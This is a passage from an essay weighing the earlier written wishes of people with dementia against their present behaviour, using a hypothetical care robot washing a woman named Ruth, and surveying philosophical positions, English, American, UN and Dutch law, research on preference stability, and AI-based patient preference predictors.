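A push against the robot's arm wouldn't pass Jaworska's test by itself. If Ruth said, "I've spent my life getting scrubbed up for other people, and I'm done with it," that probably would, even if she didn't know what year it was. A pattern in her behaviour could also be evidence. If she accepted a wash from her daughter but always resisted strangers, she might be protecting her privacy, and carers could respect that without giving up on washing her. Ruth's contentment by the window is weaker evidence, because not minding being unwashed is very different from valuing it.

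### Transformative experience

Jaworska's volunteer may have cared about helping others all her life. It is harder to know what to do when a value is new or an old one has disappeared. Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, discusses a real woman, called Mrs Black, who was diagnosed with mid-stage dementia at 85 and could not recall her family's names or faces. Her nurses found her exceptionally happy. When she developed a dangerous bacterial infection, her main caregivers wanted to treat it. Her son objected that she had a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her family.

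Walsh argues that dementia is a transformative experience, an idea she takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. A person can't properly imagine such an experience before she has it, and it changes some of the main things she cares about. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul agrees that dementia can be transformative, and gives fighting in a war and having a first child as other examples. Wijsbek and Nys, in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, use parenthood to illustrate the difficulty. Becoming a parent changes how someone judges being a parent, and she can't consult that later judgement when deciding whether to have children. In the same way, Mrs Black could not consult the contented woman she would become.

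Paul adds that no higher-order preference stays constant through the change and could settle the conflict. This is a problem for Davis's theory of resolution preferences. Ruth wrote that her earlier wish should win, but on Paul's view that instruction is just another of the earlier Ruth's preferences, which the later Ruth may not share. But if no neutral standpoint exists, the later Ruth's preference has no automatic priority either. Paul's lesson for families is that they should not blame themselves if they cannot reconcile what their relative wants now with what she wanted before.

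Several commentators thought that Walsh had misdescribed dementia. Ralf Jox objected that experiences can transform someone only if she stores, remembers and compares them. Walsh replied that people can change without knowing it, as when childhood abuse transforms survivors who do not remember it. She conceded that some people with severe dementia may not fit Paul's account. She also reports an objection from Govind Persad that is harder to answer. He holds that some people are right to fear the change because they do not value being transformed in that way. A woman may be unable to imagine how it will feel not to recognise her children, and still have good reason not to want to become someone who doesn't mind.

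### Losing values and choosing them

Jongsma's main objection to Walsh is that people with dementia lose old values rather than gain new ones through experience. She contrasts them with an athlete who, after an accident leaves him unable to run, stops valuing running and develops other values. The athlete chooses what to care about next, but people with dementia do not choose what they forget, so she argues that the values they still express should not take priority over those they held earlier.

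Sergeant answers that people choose few of their values. Most come from parents, schooling and chance meetings, and others respect these values because the person affirms them as her own. He then describes Carl, a 60-year-old schoolteacher who looked after his grandmother Diana as a teenager, until she no longer recognised him. Carl tells his physician that he does not want life-extending care if he ever reaches that stage.

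In the first version, a car crash damages Carl's memory and he forgets what happened to Diana. When his physician reminds him of his earlier wishes, he says that whether he can recognise his family should no longer affect his care. In the second version, Carl instead develops Alzheimer's disease and loses the same memories, along with much else. He enjoys the newspaper, the birds and the company of other patients, and says, "things are simpler now, but I've learned to enjoy the experiences I have left." Sergeant thinks doctors should respect the new values in both versions, because Carl affirms them and can still value things. He thinks it makes no moral difference that Carl did not choose to lose the memories.

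The crash case is a good objection to Jongsma's distinction as she states it. Carl did not choose to forget Diana, but it would be outrageous to hold him to instructions that he has heard and rejected. However, Carl still has decision-making capacity after the crash. He knows about his old wish and can cancel it, as he could have done the day before the crash for any reason or none. His new decision would bind his doctors even if his values had not changed.

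Most people would be much less sure what Carl's doctors should do if the crash had also taken away his capacity, even though his change of values would have the same cause. In that version, he forgets Diana and enjoys his days, but he cannot follow an explanation of his earlier instructions. So the original example shows that an unchosen change of values does not invalidate a decision made with capacity, but not that such a change can cancel an earlier decision when the person can no longer make a new one.

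Sergeant anticipates a version of this worry and replies that autonomy comes in degrees, because a person can understand a decision more or less well and have more or less control over it. Someone who falls below the threshold for capacity may still have partial autonomy, and he compares such a person with a young child whose preferences adults should take seriously. This is a good reason to give Carl's present values some weight, but it does not establish that they outweigh a decision he made with full autonomy. The comparison with children is of limited help, since a child has no earlier competent decision for adults to set aside. Carl's remark about enjoying what he has left supports Sergeant's conclusion more strongly than the crash does, because Carl is comparing his present life with his earlier one and endorsing the present one. This comes close to what the research volunteer did.

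The cause of a change can still matter as evidence. If an infection makes Ruth suspicious of everyone for three days, her refusals during those days are weak evidence of what she values. Walsh argues that nobody can tell whether a change comes from damage to the brain or from the experience of living with dementia, and that carers should therefore take new preferences seriously. The cause is often impossible to tell when a change is gradual, but less often when it begins on a particular day with a fever.

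Instead of obedience to directives, Sergeant recommends a form of substituted judgment in which a relative or other decision-maker asks what the person would want *now* if she had the capacity to say so, rather than the usual question of what she would have wanted before she lost it. The decision-maker must imagine Ruth with her reasoning restored but her present values unchanged. This may be difficult, because if Ruth could reason as she did at 68, she might also start to care again about being clean, and the decision-maker can't tell from the question alone whether she would. When nobody can interpret a person's values any longer, Sergeant would let a directive inform the decision, but would follow it only if it fits the person's present interests. Walsh similarly favours treating directives as advice.

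### How people talk about dementia

Relatives often explain a change in someone by saying that the person has gone. Carter, who worked as a carer, writes in *Still There* that families frequently said things like "That's not him really". Gillett (2018), in *Advance decisions in dementia*, quotes Polly Toynbee's newspaper column about her former colleague Katharine Whitehorn, "She is not herself." Such remarks may express grief more than a theory of identity, but they make it easier to discount what the person now wants.

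Vulliermet and Kenis argue that advance directives are influenced by public debate and films that portray dementia as a monster or an enemy that leaves nothing of the person behind. They say this picture treats the most severe cases as typical and ignores how much the illness varies. Healthy people rely on it when they decide what to refuse, so they may not be properly informed about the condition they are planning for.

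The same picture affects how carers respond later. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice makes people give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Vulliermet and Kenis extend it to people who communicate without words. Someone in late dementia may push a carer away to express a need or a demand, and a carer who treats the push as meaningless has failed to listen to her. Vulliermet and Kenis also describe Mrs M., an 89-year-old widow. Soon after she had a fall, a physician certified that she was unable to express her will. She improved, and on good days she could follow basic conversations, but because of the certificate other people went on making decisions without consulting her. A robot that relied on an old finding about Ruth's capacity could repeat this mistake every morning.

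It is less clear how much the criticism weakens the directives themselves. A widespread, exaggerated fear can still be partly right, and Vulliermet and Kenis accept that dementia deprives people of important abilities. Their argument is strongest against directives that refuse treatment because the writer expects to become an empty shell. In her directive, Ruth assumes that she will still be someone whose cleanliness matters, although a horror of becoming a smelly old woman in a home may have partly motivated it. Vulliermet and Kenis would keep directives but require carers to interpret them, and they suggest that the present person's interests may carry more weight than the earlier person's.

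### What the positions mean for Ruth

The table applies these writers' arguments to a washing robot, which none of them discusses. The table assumes that Ruth lacks capacity for the decision and that missing a wash today would not harm her health.

| Position | Ruth pushes the arm away | Ruth is content and unwashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present welfare (Dresser) | Stop if washing would distress her more than it helps her | Leave her, or offer a wash she might enjoy |
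| Personal identity | The directive has no authority; decide by her welfare and present wishes | The same |
| Capacity to value (Jaworska) | Stop if the push expresses something she values; otherwise decide by her welfare | Her ease alone does not show a new value, so her old one may still count |
| Transformative experience (Walsh) | Treat the directive as advice and take the refusal seriously | Treat the directive as advice and take her contentment seriously |
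| Losing and choosing (Jongsma) | The earlier wish keeps its priority, since she did not choose to lose the value behind it | The same, and carers can follow it without overcoming resistance |
| Present values (Sergeant) | Ask what she would want now if she could explain herself | Ask the same question; the directive is only a guide |
| Stigma and credibility (Vulliermet and Kenis) | Treat the push as communication and find out what it means | Do not assume that her contentment is empty; interpret the directive in light of it |

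## How does the law weigh earlier wishes against present ones?

Legal systems differ over how far an earlier wish should govern a person who has lost capacity. Much depends on whether the person asked others to leave her alone or to do something to her. If Ruth lived in England and had refused a particular operation in writing at 68, her surgeons would probably have to respect that refusal when she was 81. Her instruction that carers should wash her every day, even if she objects, would not be legally binding.

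### Refusing care in advance and demanding it

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs these questions in England and Wales. It lets adults make an "advance decision", a binding form of advance directive that can only refuse treatment. The person must have capacity when she makes it and must specify the treatment she doesn't want. A valid advance decision that covers the situation has the same effect as a refusal she makes today with capacity. In *Re AB*, the judge, Poole (2025), said that such a decision can stop life-sustaining treatment regardless of the patient's best interests. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) gives the example of Brenda Grant, whose hospital fed her artificially for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle their claim.

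According to the Act's official Code of Practice, which Ruck Keene quotes, no one has a legal right to demand a specific treatment, "either at the time or in advance". A request still counts as a past wish when others work out what is best for the person, and it carries more weight if she wrote it down.

This rule makes sense in medicine, where a demand might oblige a doctor to give useless treatment. It seems less suited to washing, since any decent care home would wash a resident who asked. But Ruth is also asking her carers to continue after she objects, and she could not have required that of them even when she was well. If, at 68, she had told a nurse, "Wash me tomorrow, whatever I say," and then refused the next day, the nurse would have had to stop.

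Ruth's instruction also falls outside the rules on advance decisions because it concerns personal care. The Legal Action Group explains that an advance decision can only cover treatment proposed by someone providing health care, not personal care, and adds that there is "no right to die in squalor". Under the Code, an advance decision cannot refuse basic care, which includes warmth, shelter, the offer of food and water, and actions to keep a person clean. Halliday and McHale point out that this exclusion does not appear in the text of the Act. If Ruth had hated being handled and written that nobody should ever wash her, that would not have been binding either. However, the exclusion only limits what people can refuse in advance, and does not permit carers to wash an unwilling person by force.

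Ruth's document is therefore what Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* page calls an advance statement. These can cover more than advance decisions can. Carers should consult them, but they are not legally binding.

### Conduct that cancels an advance refusal

The English cases on binding refusals are still relevant to Ruth because judges have considered clauses like her "even if I later object". Under section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance decision is invalid if the person withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave an attorney authority over the same treatment, or has done "anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining [her] fixed decision".

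In 2003, before the Act, Mr Justice Munby held that an irrevocable advance directive was a legal impossibility, and compared signing one to selling oneself into slavery. Ruck Keene concludes that an advance decision cannot contain a binding instruction to ignore behaviour that seems to contradict it. E, a woman with severe anorexia, had signed a document with such an instruction, and the judge in her case indicated in 2012 that he would have found it invalid. Ruck Keene thinks a court could strike out that sentence and keep the rest. In England, then, Ruth's clause would have no force even if she had attached it to a refusal of surgery. Davis's resolution preference, a person's choice about which of her conflicting wishes should prevail, cannot bind others there if she wants the earlier wish to override everything she does later.

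It is less clear whether the law should count what someone does after losing capacity. On a narrow reading of section 25, only earlier conduct matters, and doctors might have to withhold treatment from a patient who is begging for it. Poole (2021) rejected that reading in *Re PW*. Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour, had signed a refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances" in 2001. When a geriatrician asked whether she would accept a transfusion to save her life, she said she would, "if it was clean blood", meaning free from disease. Half an hour later she refused, and said she had made her peace with Jehovah. The geriatrician first thought she had capacity to refuse, but later changed his mind, regarding her second set of answers as formulaic and her first as showing some thought. Poole ruled that her advance decision was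 no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

*Re PW* gives less support to present wishes than it seems to, because the judge, Poole, also relied on what Mrs W had done earlier. In 2020, when he presumed she had capacity, she gave her children power of attorney without mentioning blood, although she knew they disliked her religion. In 2021 she asked staff to remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records. Neither act clearly shows that she had changed her mind about transfusions. She had expressly withheld from her children the power to decide on life-sustaining treatment, as someone relying on an existing refusal might do. Her words about Jehovah may also have sounded formulaic because she had held the same conviction for decades. Poole acknowledged that the evidence was mixed.

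In another case, *Re QQ*, the judge thought that fleeting statements accepting treatment would not by themselves have cancelled a valid refusal. So a court may consider what a person says or does after losing capacity, but it shouldn't try too hard to find an inconsistency with the refusal. If Ruth had made a binding refusal of a treatment, reaching for it once would probably not cancel the refusal, but asking for it every day for a month might.

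Under the Act, an advance decision also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the person didn't anticipate and which would have changed her decision. Someone could argue that this covers a patient who never expected to feel as she does now. Ruck Keene warns that this argument comes "perilously close to replacing P's autonomy with paternalism" (P is the patient). The argument would be hard to use against Ruth, who foresaw that she might object, though she may not have imagined objecting to a robot.

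### Best interests and restraint

Because Ruth's instruction does not bind her carers, they must decide what is in her best interests. The Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant that she wrote while she had capacity, along with her beliefs and values. They must also consult people such as her daughter where practicable, and encourage Ruth to take part in the decision. The Act does not rank either past or present wishes above the other. In *Aintree v James*, a 2013 judgment that Poole quotes, Lady Hale said that decision-makers should consider matters from the patient's point of view, but that the patient's wishes need not prevail. She added that a patient's past views might have changed under the strain of his present predicament. Dworkin and Dresser could both argue for their conclusions under the best-interests test.

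An earlier wish that fails as an advance decision can still determine the outcome. In *Barnsley Hospital v MSP* (2020), a man's written refusal was invalid because nobody had witnessed it. *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025) reports that the court nonetheless upheld his family's wish to withhold artificial nutrition and hydration, because he had said that life with a surgically created opening in his bowel would be intolerable. He was unconscious, so no present wish conflicted with his earlier one.

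Ruth's push means that washing her might require force. Under section 6 of the Act, restraint includes using or threatening force to do something the person resists. A carer who restrains her must reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and serious the harm is. Holding Ruth's arm while someone washes her would count as restraint. If her skin were breaking down, brief restraint might be lawful once gentler methods had failed. On an ordinary morning, with no such harm to prevent, restraint would be very hard to justify.

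The Act does not define harm, so Ruth's carers could argue that going unwashed harms her by her own earlier standards. But that argument would allow almost any strongly worded directive to authorise force, and section 6 contains no exception for people who agreed to restraint beforehand. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, considered letting people consent in advance to confinement. According to Ruck Keene, the Commission would not have let others rely on that consent where the person's actions clearly indicated that they shouldn't. Under the same principle, Ruth's carers could no longer rely on her earlier instruction about washing once her resistance was clear.

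In the second version, where Ruth is content by the window, her carers can do more to follow her earlier wish. Her written statement is a good reason to offer her a wash, and to try again later with warm towels or a carer she likes. None of this requires restraint as long as she goes along with it.

The Code of Practice was under review in January 2026, when Ruck Keene updated his paper, but he described the same statutory tests for advance decisions. *Re AB* shows that these tests can be hard to apply in practice. AB, a man in his forties, had apparently signed a living will about a month before a cardiac arrest damaged his brain. His doctors did not receive it until nearly four months after the injury, and his family disputed whether it was genuine. Ruck Keene quotes Poole's observation that a clinician is unlikely to know from such a document alone whether the patient has since withdrawn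 it. He advised clinicians to ask family or friends. A robot that reads only a stored file would have the same difficulty and would need a person to make those enquiries.

### The United States

American courts have given earlier refusals strong authority. The legal scholar Norman Cantor writes in *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives* that every American jurisdiction accepts precedent autonomy, whether a person expressed her wishes in a formal directive or informally. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Delaware let a daughter withdraw artificial nutrition from her 88-year-old mother, who had said before her stroke that she did not want to be kept alive in a helpless state. In 2022 a New York court allowed a malpractice claim against a doctor who had given a life-extending antibiotic to a patient with advanced dementia despite the patient's directive.

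Cantor and colleagues test this authority with the invented case of Lee, a former newspaper editor who signed a directive refusing all life-saving treatment once she could no longer read and understand a newspaper. Five years later she doesn't recognise her daughter, but she enjoys music and television. She has pneumonia that an oral antibiotic would cure, and she says, "I want to keep living." Cantor would withhold the antibiotic because Lee can no longer reflect on the values behind her directive and so cannot revoke it. His co-author William Choi would give her the antibiotic. He argues that breaking a directive is a lesser harm than letting someone die who wants to live.

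Cantor's best argument is that doctors already discount what such patients say when following it would lead to death. If Lee had no directive and said she would rather die, doctors would not treat that as decisive, so he thinks her wish to live should not be decisive either. But doctors who override an impulsive refusal of an antibiotic do so for the patient's health, whereas withholding one from Lee deprives her of a life she enjoys. The precedents do not resolve this either. In the Delaware case, for example, Cantor and colleagues do not describe the mother as asking to live, and they accept that there is no definitive resolution yet.

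Cantor's claim about revocation is also too general, because statutes in Texas and Illinois let a person revoke a directive regardless of her mental state. If Lee were in either state, her doctors would have to decide whether her words amounted to a revocation. By contrast, Cantor cites a 2024 Oklahoma Supreme Court decision that revocation should ordinarily require "clear and convincing" proof.

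American law gives Ruth's instruction little support in any of these states. The cases Cantor relies on protect a person's right to control what others do to her body, mostly by letting her refuse interventions, but Ruth's instruction calls for one.

### Will and preferences under the UN Convention

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is critical of laws that take decisions away from people because they have an impairment. Article 12 requires states to recognise people with disabilities as equal before the law and to respect their "rights, will and preferences". Bennett and colleagues explain that this moves the law from letting others make decisions for people towards helping them make their own. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands have ratified the Convention, but the United States has only signed it.

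In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the Convention interpreted Article 12 more radically than most national laws do. It rejected tests of mental capacity as grounds for denying a person legal capacity, the power to make decisions that others must recognise. If significant efforts fail to establish what someone wants, the committee would replace the best-interests test with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". English law still uses both capacity and best-interests tests. The committee's comments are authoritative interpretations of the Convention, but they do not bind national courts.

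The committee supports advance planning and would let the person herself specify when a directive takes effect and when it ends. It describes directives as a way to make a person's wishes known when she may be unable to communicate them. But Ruth is still communicating, and while her document seems to state her will, her push expresses a preference. The comment gives no clear rule for choosing between them.

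The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed such a rule. He defines a person's will as her deeper, more stable commitments and her preferences as what she is inclined to want now. When they conflict, he would generally prioritize her will. This would help explain why the Convention uses both words, but it comes close to Dworkin's distinction between critical and experiential interests and has some of the same problems. A carer could describe Ruth's signed instruction as her will and her fear as a mere preference, then wash her by force in the name of her rights. That would be hard to reconcile with the committee's condemnation of forced treatment. It would also assume that nothing Ruth cares about at 81 can be part of her will, which Jaworska gives good reason to doubt.

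Respect for a person's will and preferences can also conflict with her right to health under Article 25, as Bennett and colleagues point out. If Ruth kept refusing washes until her skin became infected, a carer would have to consider both rights, and the Convention does not specify how to weigh them.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

The clearest judgment on acting on an earlier wish despite a person's present behaviour comes from the Netherlands. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia, but a later version of her statement said she wanted it when she herself thought the time had come. After moving into a home, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was not yet time. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without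 telling her. When the woman moved as if to get up during the fatal injection, her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

Prosecutors brought a criminal case, and a court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that outcome in April 2020. It held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will, provided that the case meets the other statutory requirements, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The request must cover the patient's current situation. If its wording is unclear, the doctor may use other evidence of what the patient meant.

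Under the court's ruling, what a patient says or does can still prevent euthanasia if it shows that her condition isn't the one she described in her request. Her behaviour is evidence about whether the request applies, but it does not automatically revoke the request. A remark that it is "not yet time" could therefore matter a great deal, especially if her request left the timing to her. The judgment leaves much to the doctor's interpretation, and relatives or other doctors might interpret the same behaviour differently.

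Even if an earlier request can justify ending a life, it does not follow that one can justify a wash. Dutch law permits a doctor to carry out euthanasia but never obliges her to, so even in this case the earlier request did not bind anyone. The request must also coincide with unbearable suffering. Ruth is not suffering from being unwashed in either version of her case, and washing her against her will could make her suffer. Each wash would also give her carers more evidence that she disliked it.

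Dutch law has a separate statute for daily care, the Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020. Under the Act, care that a person with dementia resists generally counts as involuntary. Staff may give it only to prevent serious harm, and they must first look for voluntary alternatives. A Dutch carer deciding whether to wash Ruth would start from the Act and reach much the same answer as under the English rules on restraint.

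### Care by a robot

None of these laws has specific rules for what a robot should do when someone refuses care. The Convention comes closest, because Article 4 requires states to support research into assistive technologies, which Bennett and colleagues take to include robots. Writing in 2017, they found very little legal analysis of these technologies. They also cite a suggestion that people should decide about assistive technologies when they are diagnosed. Those decisions might include an agreement about robots.

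The English rules would still apply to the people who use the machine. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects a carer if she has taken reasonable steps to find out whether the recipient has capacity, and reasonably believes, when she acts, that the recipient lacks it and that the care is in the recipient's best interests. These conditions assume a human carer who can form and revise beliefs. If a robot kept washing Ruth after she pushed it away, with no staff watching, the care home would struggle to show that anyone had held the required beliefs at that moment.

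## How accurately can a person's earlier wishes be known or predicted?

No one can give weight to Ruth's earlier wishes without knowing what they were. Her signed directive leaves little doubt about what she wrote at 68, but she may have changed her mind before she lost capacity, or misjudged what dementia would be like. Most people write no directive, so their relatives, or perhaps a computer program, have to work out what they would have said.

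### How often people change their minds

Researchers measure how stable people's wishes are by asking the same people about the same decisions more than once. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients kept their preferences and roughly 30% changed them unpredictably. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) found more change in 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences, such as whether they wanted resuscitation or where they wanted to die.

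The two results are closer than they look. Murali and colleagues counted patients as unstable if they changed their answer even once, including those who later changed it back. When a study gave several figures, the researchers used the highest. Earlier reviews had relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better-quality studies in the new review, each additional round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their answers. Some of these patients had probably reconsidered, but others may just have answered a hard hypothetical question differently on a bad day.

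Nine studies tested whether age predicted a change in wishes and eight tested gender, and none found a link. Health, mood and understanding of the illness mattered more, though the evidence for each comes from a handful of studies. In one, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. People with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change.

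The last finding is mildly reassuring about Ruth, who had a definite view. But she wrote her directive in good health, 13 years before anyone tried to apply it, whereas these patients were already seriously ill. Also, 17 of the 25 studies each looked at only one illness, which was cancer, heart failure or kidney failure rather than dementia.

General values may last longer than choices about particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, with 82 taking part at the start and 64 at the end. The importance they gave to being comfortable and to remaining independent each stayed the same for 86%, compared with 61% for extending life. However, Murali and colleagues found that broad goals changed about as often as specific preferences. A stable value can also leave the decision open. If Ruth has always wanted to be comfortable,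 that could be a reason to wash her or to leave her alone.

### Imagining life with dementia

Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018), in *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, tested how much people's picture of dementia affects which treatments they would refuse. They asked 278 women around Bonn, aged 19 to 89, whether they would want life-saving treatment in five situations, ranging from antibiotics for pneumonia to artificial feeding in a coma. About two thirds of the women imagined already having advanced dementia, and the rest imagined being physically frail but mentally well. Those who imagined dementia were less willing to accept treatment, by a fairly small 0.34 standard deviations on average.

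The 185 women in the dementia group then watched one of two films, each six and a half minutes long and taken from the same documentary about a woman with dementia. One film showed tasks she could no longer manage, while relatives talked about the abilities she had lost. The other showed what she could still do. When the women answered the questions again, those who had seen the second film were more willing to accept treatment, by 0.45 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant only for pneumonia and for an aneurysm about to burst, where treatment could bring a full recovery and the women had been undecided beforehand.

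Every woman in this part of the experiment saw a film, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the hopeful film raised willingness or the bleak one lowered it. Nobody rewrote a real directive, and Volhard and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasted. They mention an earlier trial by Volandes and colleagues in which people watched a woman with dementia who could not communicate, walk or eat, and then more often chose comfort care. Film can therefore push people in either direction, which is a problem when using it to help them plan.

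Volhard and colleagues believe the hopeful picture is more realistic for a substantial share of people with dementia who live in supportive surroundings. The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not measure how people with dementia rate their own lives. They point out that people commonly adapt to acquired disabilities. They also say there is empirical evidence that treatment preferences change once someone has dementia, but the title of the paper they cite, *The implausibility of response shifts in dementia patients* by Jongsma, Sprangers and van de Vathorst, suggests it may not support this.

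A proper test would record what healthy people expect and then ask the same people about their lives after they develop dementia. It would take decades, and many could not answer by the late stage. Some early-stage patients postponed their directives, and nurses reported that Mrs Black was happy. This is some evidence that healthy people expect too little of life with dementia, though nurses can mistake placidity for happiness. Ruth at 68 was plausibly too pessimistic, but no one can say by how much.

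### How well relatives predict

Researchers test relatives' predictions by asking a patient who still has capacity what she would want in an imagined medical situation, then asking a relative to predict her answer. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that relatives do no better than chance. That seems to understate their accuracy if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

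But a coin flip is too low a standard for judging relatives' predictions. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, studied 5,373 older Americans and found that 69% would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. A stranger who guessed "reject" for everyone would be right 69% of the time. The relatives in the other research faced different questions, so their accuracy is not directly comparable with this figure. But a relative could score in the high sixties on some questions just by knowing what most people want.

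These tests also assume that relatives are trying to predict what the patient would want. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, note that relatives making real decisions often reinterpret or override a patient's preferences under stress or during a family conflict. Ruth's daughter, for example, might know exactly what her mother wrote but override it because she cannot bear to see it done.

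### Living wills and conversations

People whose relatives might guess their wishes wrongly can write a living will, a directive about treatment near the end of life. In "Enough" (2004), the psychologist Angela Fagerlin and the legal scholar Carl Schneider argued that living wills had failed and that policy should stop promoting them. For a living will to work, a person has to write one, know what she will want and say it clearly. The document has to reach the people making the decision, and they have to understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider argued that each of these steps often fails. They preferred that people appoint someone they trust to decide for them.

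More recent work describes many of the same failures. In their 2025 review, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo and colleagues report that most people make no directive and existing ones often don't address the situation that arises. Sim and colleagues report that clinicians frequently cannot obtain forms completed elsewhere. Many people do not know they can update their documents, and people often do so only during an acute threat such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

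Storing Ruth's directive in the robot would make it available at the bedside but no easier to interpret. That problem might get worse if carers assumed that the robot had already worked out what the directive meant.

Defenders of advance care planning reply that the conversations matter more than the document, because they let relatives and clinicians learn a person's reasons and apply them to events she did not foresee. Murali and colleagues similarly want planning to prepare patients and families for decisions as they arise, instead of relying on recorded preferences. This is a good answer to the complaint that documents go out of date, but a weaker one to the complaint about relatives, because a daughter who has had the conversation still has to remember it and set aside her own wishes. Sim and colleagues add that planning should be continuous but often becomes a single session spent filling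 in a form. Murali and colleagues also acknowledge recent doubts about whether planning reliably leads to the care people said they wanted.

In Ruth's case, a conversation with her daughter might have supplied the reason that her directive leaves out.

### How a machine would reconstruct a wish

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatment decisions and record each respondent's characteristics, such as age and sex. When a patient lost decision-making capacity, a program would look up how people like her had answered and report her most likely choice. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it is not based on her own values or reasons.

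Earp and colleagues answered this objection in 2024 with a personalized version. They would start with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to produce text, and train it further on material by or about one person. This might include her emails, interviews, questionnaires and medical records, preferably with permission she gave while she had capacity. Clinicians would describe the situation to the model, which would predict what she would have chosen and could also give a reason. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father. His relatives could read the email themselves and judge how much weight to give it. Earp and colleagues have not yet finished and tested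 a detailed prototype.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that predicting which words someone would write is a different task from predicting which treatment she would choose. Predicting her words can substitute for predicting her choice when her writings bear directly on the decision. The man's email does, but a relative might also have found it by searching. The task is harder when someone never wrote about care, because the model would have to infer her wishes from messages about holidays and grandchildren.

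The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that a personalized model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data when a patient's views are unusual. Earp and colleagues think the right training could prevent this, but that only experiments can show whether it does. Other critics doubt that people show their real selves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people planning their care with a doctor may also give answers that make them look good.

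### Tests of the predictors

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor themselves. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Two studies by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues at Duke University tested the language model GPT-4 on synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from real patients' choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used treatment choices by people with a history of cancer, and *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* used choices between donor kidneys. Sim and colleagues had people train an agent based on a later model, GPT-4o, to make resuscitation decisions for them.

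| Choice to predict | Whose choice | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resuscitation or not | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | The person's own survey answer | Up to 70.6% |
| One of two treatments | 50 synthetic patients | The generated answer | 70.5%, after 28 examples from the same patient |
| One of two donor kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | The generated answer | 75.5% after one example, 80.0% after five |
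| Resuscitation in five scenarios | 15 people in workshops | Agreement between person and agent | 86.7% |

The Swiss result is the most informative because it compares a program with relatives on real people's answers to the same question. The researchers built one version that used only demographic facts, another that added the kind of data found in medical records, and a third that had richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than their own partners did. The success of even the demographic version suggests that partners make mistakes because they don't know, or ignore, what most people of that age and background want. A program that was right 70.6% of the time would still be wrong for about three people in ten about whether they wanted resuscitation.

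The highest score in the table is the least persuasive, because the agent had only to apply preferences that the workshop participants had entered on the screen just before the scenario. The participants were 41 to 68 years old, well educated and mostly in work. The result shows that the agent could follow recent instructions fairly well, but it is little evidence of how well the agent could reconstruct the wishes of someone who stopped being able to explain them years ago.

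In the kidney study, a statistical model generated the synthetic patients' choices, so GPT-4 was partly recovering a pattern that the researchers had built in. Real people's choices may be less orderly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn real respondents' moral views about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the models twenty examples of a person's decisions produced little or no improvement in their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when respondents could also say that they were undecided, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. This is weaker evidence against the proposal of Earp and colleagues, since they would retrain the model on a person's data instead of just showing it examples. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models may do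 better.

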